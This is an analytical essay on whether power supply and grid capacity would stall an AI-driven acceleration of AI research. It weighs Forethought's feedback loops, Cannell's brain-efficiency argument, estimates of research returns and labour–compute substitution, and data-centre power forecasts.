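# Electricity and grid capacity as a limit on accelerating AI research

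## The argument that power shortages would stall an AI research cascade

A research cascade is progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that speeds up because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Each improvement would help the systems find the next one sooner, and work that once took years might take months. The statistician I. J. Good described this mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers often call this event the singularity.

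AI systems run on specialised chips in data centers, and the largest data centers draw as much electricity as heavy industrial plants. Utilities take years to build power plants and transmission lines, and a new data center may wait a long time for its connection to the grid. Some analysts therefore conclude that a cascade would soon run short of power, even if Good's reasoning is sound and the machines are able to improve themselves.

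### Three feedback loops

A cascade could run through several parts of the industry, which differ a good deal in how much electricity they need. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, training data and other techniques that get more out of the same chips. In the chip technology loop, they take over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits on silicon. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots increase the number of chips by doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

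Each loop has a delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months. A new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and be produced in quantity, and a new factory takes years to build. Forethought expects the software loop to start first, partly because its delay is the shortest and partly because software research happens entirely on computers. A loop then accelerates only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. Forethought puts the odds of that at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. These are judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

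Forethought also gives what it calls very rough estimates of how far each loop could go before it met physical limits. It measures this in effective compute, which is the amount of computing done multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Software might add about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and chip technology about six. Chip production might add five more with energy captured on Earth, and another nine if people could capture the sun's entire output.

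The software loop can run on a fixed stock of chips with constant power use, which is called software-only acceleration. The chip technology loop raises the number of operations a chip performs per joule of energy. Forethought's ceiling for it is Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Only the chip production loop needs a growing supply of electricity, because it increases the number of chips. A power shortage therefore threatens chip production, the loop Forethought expects to come last, more directly than the software loop, which it expects to come first.

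### Situational defeaters

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recast Good's reasoning as a formal argument that there will be AI of human level, then AI of greater than human level, then AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Defeaters are motivational when nobody wants to take the next step or somebody prevents it. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances. Chalmers's examples are disasters and resource limitations, and the latter would include a power shortage.

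A power shortage would be a defeater, so someone who expects one to stop the cascade can accept Good's reasoning and still expect no explosion. Diminishing returns, which Chalmers classes as a structural obstacle, would mean that Good's mechanism fails. This would happen if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence yielded only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after.

Chalmers concedes in a footnote, however, that there is a blurry line between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances that mean the capacity was never there, and that resource limitations might fall on either side. If an AI system needs a great many computers to test its ideas and cannot get them, it is reasonable to doubt that it ever had the capacity to design a better system.

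Chalmers discusses energy briefly. He notes that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" for lack of resources such as energy, and that the same could happen here. But he thinks foreseeable energy resources will likely suffice for many generations of greater-than-human AI, which would probably find further ways to exploit energy, and he considers motivational defeaters more likely. He gives no figures. He also addresses how much energy exists, whereas the present argument concerns how fast it can be delivered to a particular site, which a shortage of transformers can delay even in a country with a century's supply of gas.

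### The four premises

Set out step by step, the argument from power runs as follows.

1. A research cascade needs a growing amount of computing.
2. A growing amount of computing needs a growing supply of power.
3. Utilities and developers cannot supply that power in time.
4. The delay is long enough to count as a stall.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. The first fails if software improvements alone can accelerate research far enough. The second holds only after adjusting for gains in chip efficiency. If computing grew fourfold in a year while computation per joule rose by a factor of 1.4, power would have to grow by a factor of about 2.9. If efficiency rose as fast as computing, power would not need to grow at all.

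The third premise is about timing. It concerns time to power, the time from the decision to build until a site has usable electricity. A power plant that opens in 2032 won't help when chips arrive in 2028. Power also slows the cascade only if it is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace, so that more of any other input does not help. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* compares this to liquid leaving a bottle, which flows only as fast as the neck allows. AI progress depends on search, computation, storage and much else, and any of them could be the bottleneck. For example, if chips are scarcer than electricity, new power plants will not speed up progress.

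Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the delay is compared with. A six-month delay sets the software loop back by two full rounds of training, at Forethought's estimate of three months a round, but it is short compared with the years it takes to build a chip factory.

### Four effects a power limit could have

The word "stall" covers several outcomes. A power shortage might prevent a cascade altogether, if developers could never run enough AI researchers to start one. It might delay the start without slowing the later pace. It might slow the pace, so that one year's gains take three years. Or the cascade might start on time and run at full speed, then stop growing when its computers needed more power than anyone could generate.

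Evidence for one of these four claims often doesn't support another. Long waits for grid connections support a later start or a slower pace, but not a cap, because the waits end. Physical limits on chips and energy capture bear on the cap, but if Forethought is even roughly right, that cap is vastly higher than present computing capacity. Prevention is the hardest of the four to defend because it requires a shortage that never ends, or at least one that outlasts the patience of everyone trying to build the systems.

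### Watt's Law

Maryam Cope argues emphatically that power already limits AI progress in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling on American Innovation*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. For decades, Cope explains, manufacturers made transistors smaller, which let them run at lower voltage, so computers improved without using much more power. The voltage stopped falling in the mid-2000s. AI then brought clusters of thousands of chips that run together for weeks. Cope's "Watt's Law" is a rule of thumb for this new period. It holds that AI capability scales with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which can be measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per joule.

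CSIS concludes from this that power is now "the significant binding constraint on AI progress", but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. One example is Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 63,744 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work), which draws around 38.7 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 to 40,000 homes. This shows that big computers need a lot of electricity, but it doesn't show that the electricity came late. Another example is ASML's 2024 warning to investors that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability" if the industry did not deal with cost and power. Cope reads this as a telling admission from the firm at the center of efforts to shrink transistors. But ASML has a commercial interest in the warning, because it sells the machines that make more efficient chips, and customers who fear an energy ceiling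 have a reason to buy those machines.

Cope identifies the relevant constraints: connection times, transmission capacity, shortages of transformers and switchgear, and permits. But she does not measure how long data centers wait or how many chips sit idle in the meantime, and the third premise depends on those numbers. Her formula can also support the opposite conclusion. If capability is the product of power and efficiency, a developer short of power can work on efficiency, where Cope expects gains that may outpace the old rate of progress in chips.

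### The debate over brain efficiency

The engineer Jacob Cannell makes a more theoretical case in his essay *Brain Efficiency*, which set off a long argument on the forum LessWrong. He argues that the human brain, which computes on about 10 watts, is close to the practical physical limits on energy efficiency. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than those limits allow, engineers who matched it could still improve hardware a millionfold, and a cascade might make those improvements quickly. Cannell estimates that a GPU from 2021 does a comparable number of operations on about 300 watts and is itself only one or two orders of magnitude from its own limits. Matching the brain would therefore use up most of the remaining room for improvement, and progress after that would be slower.

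Near the end of the essay, Cannell estimates that developers who knew the brain's remaining secrets could run about 1,000 human-like agents on about as many GPUs, at a kilowatt or less per agent. Cannell also estimates that the world could support billions of these agents without a dramatic rise in power production, so the essay does not forecast an early shortage. The second estimate is optimistic, since a billion agents at one kilowatt each would need 1,000 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Still, a few million AI researchers would need only a few gigawatts, and they would greatly expand the field.

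Critics on the forum answered that AI builders have no reason to limit themselves to the energy a brain uses, since electricity costs little compared with the value of the work. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* pointed out that a system of about a megawatt would fill 100 racks and fit easily into many existing data centers. Cannell largely granted this for the first human-level systems, but held that energy would become a tight limit for an intelligence able to overpower humanity. Of the four effects, his argument supports a slower pace and a cap, but gives little support to prevention.

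The physics behind this argument has held up poorly. A post titled *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* invited experts to examine it, and Cannell helped pay the winners. He had claimed that moving a bit of information along an ordinary wire takes at least about 10 femtojoules per millimeter (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). A participant called spxtr calculated the losses in a 100-meter commercial coaxial cable. With one watt of signal going in, 0.906 watts turn to heat, and the cable could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, well under a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. The wires inside processors do use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, but spxtr attributes this to engineering constraints, which engineers can sometimes relax.

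The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, announced the results in July 2023 and judged that the wire model "seems likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. Cannell's ceiling on chip efficiency may therefore be too low, and limited power may constrain a cascade less than that ceiling implies.

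### Effective compute on a fixed power supply

Cannell's later essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* contains a formula that outlives the quarrel about wires. It answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned that an AI might race far past humanity within days. Total intelligence, Cannell proposes, is the smaller of two products. One is intelligence per operation, times operations per joule, times joules; the other puts dollars in place of joules. Either energy or money can bind. (Over a few weeks, Cannell adds, the limit would be the stock of GPUs already in existence, because new ones take months or years to arrive.) Stated as a rate, the energy side becomes an identity:

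effective compute per second = software efficiency × computation per joule × power

The argument concerns power, which is the rate of energy use. A watt is one joule per second, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough to run about 26 supercomputers like Aurora. One gigawatt running for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. A developer must secure a grid connection large enough for a training run's power before the run starts, whereas its total energy use can be added up afterwards.

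The three terms multiply, so their growth factors do too. For illustration, suppose that computation per joule improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and software efficiency by a factor of 3. The table shows effective compute over three years.

| Assumption | Computation per joule | Software efficiency | Power | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power fixed | 2.7 times | 27 times | 1 | about 74 times |
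| Power doubles every year | 2.7 times | 27 times | 8 times | about 593 times |
| Power fixed, software gains fall to 1.5 times a year | 2.7 times | 3.4 times | 1 | about 9 times |

On these assumptions, a developer with no new power still increases its effective compute by 4.2 times a year (1.4 × 3), or about 74 times in three years. A developer whose power doubles every year reaches 593 times in the same period, eight times as much. The developer with fixed power reaches 593 times after about four and a half years, so a complete freeze on new power delays it by some 17 months. Growing without new power also costs money, because computation per joule improves across a data center only as the owner replaces old chips with new ones.

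The table's last row should worry anyone reassured by the first. The accounting identity treats its three terms as if they changed independently, but they may not. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use computing. If a freeze on power also cut the yearly software gain from 3 to 1.5, effective compute would grow only about nine times in three years, and the gap between the two developers would widen from a factor of eight to a factor of 64.

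## Whether AI research can accelerate without more computers

AI research could in principle accelerate through software alone, because the AI systems doing the research are themselves programs. A better algorithm can let the same chips run more of these systems, or it can make each one more capable. Either way, more research effort goes into finding the next algorithm. If this happened, the first premise of the argument from power would be false.

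The initial workforce of AI copies could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, and a developer can use its training chips to run copies. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model of that time, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. But a copy may be a poor substitute for a person. If a system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

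### Runaway and fizzle

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. Two papers provide enough new ideas to halve the computing a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The easiest discoveries come first, so the next halving takes more papers, say three. The two researchers write these in a month and a half, and the chips can then run four. If every halving takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, twice as many researchers finish it in three quarters of the time, and efficiency becomes infinite in the model after eight months.

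If each halving instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months, the third takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is a factor of two, because the workforce doubles with each halving.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use a single number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which means all the work anyone has ever done in the field. (An improvement in capability counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.) In symbols, software efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the effort that goes into each doubling grows by the same factor from one doubling to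 the next. On fixed hardware the workforce has meanwhile doubled. Dividing effort by workforce gives the time:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

At r = 1 the ratio is 1 and growth is exponential. The table shows the first five doublings, assuming the first takes 30 days. Together they improve software 32-fold.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
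|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 98 days | 296 days |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 60 days | 219 days |
| 1.0 | the same | 30 days | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 days | 121 days |
| 3.0 | 37% shorter | 5 days | 73 days |

For any r above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about nine months at r = 1.2. This is impossible because a given set of chips limits how far software can improve, and r must fall as software nears that limit. The rows below 1 matter as much for the argument from power. Even at r = 0.7, where progress slows over time, there is a 32-fold improvement in ten months with no new chips. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the yearly growth of leading systems today from software, hardware and spending combined. The calculation overstates progress in all the rows above 1 because it assumes that ten copies working for a month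 achieve as much as one copy working for ten months. Some of the copies' work would overlap, which would move every row closer to the middle one.

### Estimates of r

Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch compared the fall in computing needed to train a system of a given quality with the growth in the number of authors publishing in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Only image recognition and reinforcement learning resemble the methods behind today's language models, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data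 rather than computing.

Eth and Davidson first adjust these numbers upward. They think counting improvements made after the main training run might double r, and counting new capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut it to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress took place while computing was growing fast, and some of the progress that seems to come from research effort may have come from bigger computers. They put the odds of a runaway on fixed hardware, if nobody intervenes, at between 30% and 60%. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought uses this estimate to support its roughly even odds for the software loop.

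These ranges include values of r both above and below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. The adjustments are matters of judgement, and they are large enough to change whether the estimates imply that progress speeds up or slows down. The measurements rule out the assumption that r for software research has always been far below 1, which a confident version of the first premise would need.

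How far runaway software progress would go is harder to estimate. Forethought describes one plausible scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows. At r = 1.2, with a first doubling of 30 days, the thousandfold improvement would take around six months. Forethought puts the theoretical speed limit at one doubling of effective compute roughly every day, about 100 times the recent pace.

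Training time would slow progress, since no number of AI researchers can use a new model before its training run ends. Developers could respond by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. But a gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model, so r has to exceed 1 by some margin. Davidson estimates that training delays would make the transition from fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

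### The need for experiments

Software progress also depends on experiments, because researchers can rarely work out on paper which training methods will succeed. Epoch estimates that in 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and other training that never fed directly into a released model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites this estimate. If experiments are this important, a million AI researchers on a fixed power supply might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Better experimental design would help for a while, but progress would then slow as ideas kept getting harder to find and each took more experiments.

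How much a shortage of computers would slow AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, usually written σ, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and laboratories respond by raising their computing per researcher by 2%, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits how much research gets done. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

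A standard formula turns σ into a speed limit. Let K be computing and L research labour, set both to 1 at today's level, and give them equal weight:

pace of progress = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks toward zero as labour grows, leaving K multiplied by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). With unlimited researchers on today's computers, the pace could rise to at most twice today's at σ = 0.5, about 6 times at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83 and 100 times at 0.87. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher.

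Epoch used this reasoning to argue against software-only acceleration. Nobody had measured σ for AI research, so Epoch took an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American factories and concluded that runaway acceleration would die out before software had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reconstructs the argument as implying a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace, and notes that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times that pace.

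### A measurement from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, from AI companies instead of using a borrowed figure. In their model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is research effort (which combines labour and computing), φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ is a penalty for working in parallel. If σ is above 1, a software-only explosion needs φ + λ to exceed 1, which is equivalent to r > 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing limits F, so r > 1 is not enough and φ alone must exceed 1. In that case a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

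Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs will shift toward computing as computing gets cheaper relative to staff, and σ is the strength of that shift. They therefore compared computing per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips, in two versions of the analysis. One treats raw computing as the input to research. The other uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, on the theory that researchers learn little about large models from small experiments.

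The two measures of computing lead to opposite conclusions. With raw computing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. With frontier experiments, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding labour without more experiments achieves nothing. The estimates differ because of relative prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories shifted their spending toward it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that a frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Measured this way, laboratories spent a larger share on experiments even as their relative price rose, which suggests that labour could not replace them.

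| Sample or method | σ with raw computing | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes, while the main result is above it. With a standard error of 0.10, the 0.89 estimate is also too close to 1 to place on either side with confidence. If σ really were 0.89, the inputs would be complements, but the ceiling under the formula with equal weights would be roughly 300 times today's pace, so the bottleneck would still be a long way off.

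The frontier result is less reliable than its consistency down the column suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error by the same factor throughout would do no harm, but they warn that if the true ratio changed, the frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression fits almost perfectly.

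Read literally, the version of the model that looks worst for software-only acceleration comes close to permitting it. A constant ratio means a constant number of frontier experiments. If those experiments limited the pace of progress, effective research effort did not grow for a decade, yet algorithms kept improving at a steady percentage rate. Steady growth from constant effort means that φ is about 1, the threshold at which growth in the model becomes explosive whatever the value of σ.

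### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's article came out a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper and responds to Epoch, but several of its points apply to both. Estimates from factories cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while a cascade would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates are also short-run, and σ is closer to 1 over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become abundant. Factories take years to reorganise, but Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers might take days or weeks.

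Another objection is that factory data cover increases in the number of workers but not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as identical, which they list as a limitation.

The most important reply is that research needs experiments, and a more efficient algorithm reduces the computing needed for an experiment of a given size. Software progress would then increase both research labour and the number of experiments. Sceptics answer that the relevant experiments are those near the frontier, which grow along with the models. Davidson responds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has dropped sharply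 over ten years without slowing the improvement of algorithms. This is good evidence against a σ near zero. It does not settle whether σ is 0.7 or 1.2, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period, which may have partly compensated for the drop in experiments.

Whether AI research can accelerate without more computers therefore depends largely on how well researchers can extrapolate from small trials to large models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate makes no difference, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. An ability that kept improving as AI researchers improved would continually loosen the bottleneck. Some improvements also need few large trials, such as better prompts,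 brief additional training, and software that lets a model use tools.

Davidson's best guess is equivalent to a σ between about 0.83 and 1. On that view, a fixed supply of computing would hardly limit progress until AI research labour exceeded the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The case rests partly on Davidson's sense that a ceiling below 10 times today's pace is implausible, given the many things an unlimited number of researchers could do, such as catching errors before a run and stopping failed runs early. Davidson concedes that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling.

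No one has yet run the test that would decide whether AI research can accelerate without more computers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, calls the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain and asks for targeted trials. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. In September 2026 they still called the existing estimates of σ inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model of how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but leaves bottlenecks in training and experiments to future work.

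### Algorithms that need larger models

A fixed supply of computing power might hold back software in another way, even if experiments needed none. Hans Gundlach and others, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, found that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training was about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Many of the best discoveries help only big models. In an extreme case, new algorithms would bring no benefit until larger computers arrived. If a freeze on power held developers to a fixed scale, their software gains might drop toward 1.5 times a year, the rate assumed in the last row of the previous section's table.

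Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they kept getting larger computers. A laboratory that expects to have ten times as many chips next year has little reason to look for methods that work best on the chips it has now. If computing capacity were frozen and research labour were abundant, laboratories would have good reason to look for such methods. Past progress doesn't show how much they would find, because no leading laboratory has had to try.

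### The strength of the loop in 2026

In the calculations so far, AI systems do all the research. In 2026 they did part of it, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop was in that case. They multiplied three quantities: the return on research effort, the amount by which a more capable AI raises research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms raise capability. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates with no growth in staff or computing.

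They assume a return on effort of 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. This return is the same quantity as r, and a value of 1 is exactly the tipping point. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, and find that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each point raises research effort by about 15%, so that 4.5 points roughly double it.

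The actual figure seems to be lower. In spring 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Leading models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the evidence for any benefit was inconclusive, so the productivity gain was 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, which is too little for the loop to accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker still. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

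However, an average over more than a year hides a rising trend. In tests comparing AI systems with human researchers on decisions about the direction of AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The average Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem, but they still failed most of the complex debugging problems.

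That unevenness could produce a short burst of progress instead of sustained acceleration. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computing to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, and any further gains have to come from the other process.

Automated researchers also run on the chips that experiments need, so with a fixed power supply, running more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments and for training their successors. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The first premise is therefore somewhat stronger in practice than in the simplest models, in which the workforce doubles while the supply of experiments stays the same.

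### The value of extra power during a cascade

If r stays above 1 and σ is at least 1, existing data centers are enough for a cascade, and a shortage of new power would at most shorten it or slow its later stages. If r is below 1, software progress on fixed chips fades after an initial burst, and lasting growth depends on more computing. If σ is near zero, the same happens sooner, because even the initial burst would be small.

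Davidson favours a range between these cases, where power matters little at the start and a good deal later. With σ = 0.83 in the formula above, a thousand times today's research labour on today's computers raises the pace of progress about 10 times. Another tenfold increase in labour raises it to about 15 times today's pace, while doubling the computers instead raises it to 18. A laboratory at that point would gain more from a second data center than from ten times as many researchers, and it would need the electricity to run it.

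## How fast AI's demand for power is growing

The second premise, that more computing needs more power, has held so far. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year. Power has grown more slowly than computing mostly because chips have become more efficient.

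### Estimating the total

AI companies publish little about their electricity use, so researchers estimate it. Epoch AI starts from sales of AI chips by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It multiplies the number of each type by the chip's maximum rated power, then multiplies the result by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data center. The estimate for the end of 2025 is about 30 GW worldwide, close to the peak demand of New York State.

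A data center needs much more power than its AI chips use, because each chip depends on other equipment. Epoch AI calculated this overhead from the specifications of data centers that use Nvidia's GB200 systems. For each GPU rated at 1,000 watts, the rest of the server uses another 530 watts, including ordinary processors and the links between chips. Switches and other computing equipment outside the server add about 210 watts, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add about 700. The total is 2,440 watts, of which the GPU uses about 40%.

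The 30 GW figure is what the chips would need if they all ran at full power at once. It counts chips sold, including any in a warehouse waiting for a building with electricity, so it doesn't show that utilities supplied that much power.

Estimates of actual consumption provide a rough check on Epoch's total. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency in April 2026, estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 GW. The research firm Gartner attributes roughly 20% of data center electricity that year to AI servers, or about 11 GW, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch's total at the end of the year includes about 18 GW for servers, excluding cooling and other overhead. If that stock had doubled during 2025, its average over the year would have been about 13 GW. The two results are fairly close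 given how little data is available for either method, and idle or uninstalled machines could explain the gap.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI's total power demand in mid-2026 at "tens of gigawatts" and reports that data center power requirements are roughly doubling every year.

### The largest sites

The size of individual sites also matters, because a developer needs each site's power delivered to one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2026 the largest was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

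These figures are for computing equipment only. To get a site's total power, Epoch usually adds 20% for operators such as Google and Amazon and 40% for others. By that rule New Carlisle needs about 1,240 megawatts and Colossus 2 about 1,320, so Colossus 2 may draw more power even though it is second on the list. The estimates are not precise enough to settle the order, since about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

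The projects now under construction would not sustain the ten-month doubling. The largest that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is about 2.2 times the present record after a year and a half, a doubling time of around 16 months. If the recent trend continued, the record would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. A site that nobody has started yet could still set the record, because developers can build very fast. Ostrovsky notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. But a gigawatt site takes much more work to build, and extending the trend to 2028 assumes projects that Epoch has not yet found.

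### The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, is the most detailed forecast of power for training. It covers the largest single training runs. In early 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts. Two years later xAI trained Grok 3 in a data center in Memphis with a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts, about 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

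The forecast adds the length of training runs to the earlier relation between computing, computation per joule and power:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in computation per joule × growth in training time)

The amount of computing used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, and EPRI expects this to continue. It assumes that efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year and that training runs will get 10% to 20% longer each year. At the low end of both ranges, the power needed for training grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10), or about 2.9 a year. At the high end, it grows by a factor of about 2.3, close to the historical rate of 2.2.

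The forecast is above the historical trend because EPRI expects training time to grow more slowly. Developers used to lengthen their runs by 26% to 50% a year, which spread the same energy over more days and limited the power they needed. Many runs now exceed 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer risks releasing a model that its competitors have already overtaken. EPRI therefore expects more of the growth in computing to require extra power.

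Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. The range is wide mostly because differences in the growth rate compound. Starting from 150 MW, a little over four years of growth leads to roughly 4 GW at the low rate and 16 GW at the high rate. Epoch also notes that the upper half of the range may be too high, because if runs can't get longer, developers might let computing grow more slowly instead of building bigger clusters. Cost is also a limit, since EPRI calculates that a single training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 at this pace.

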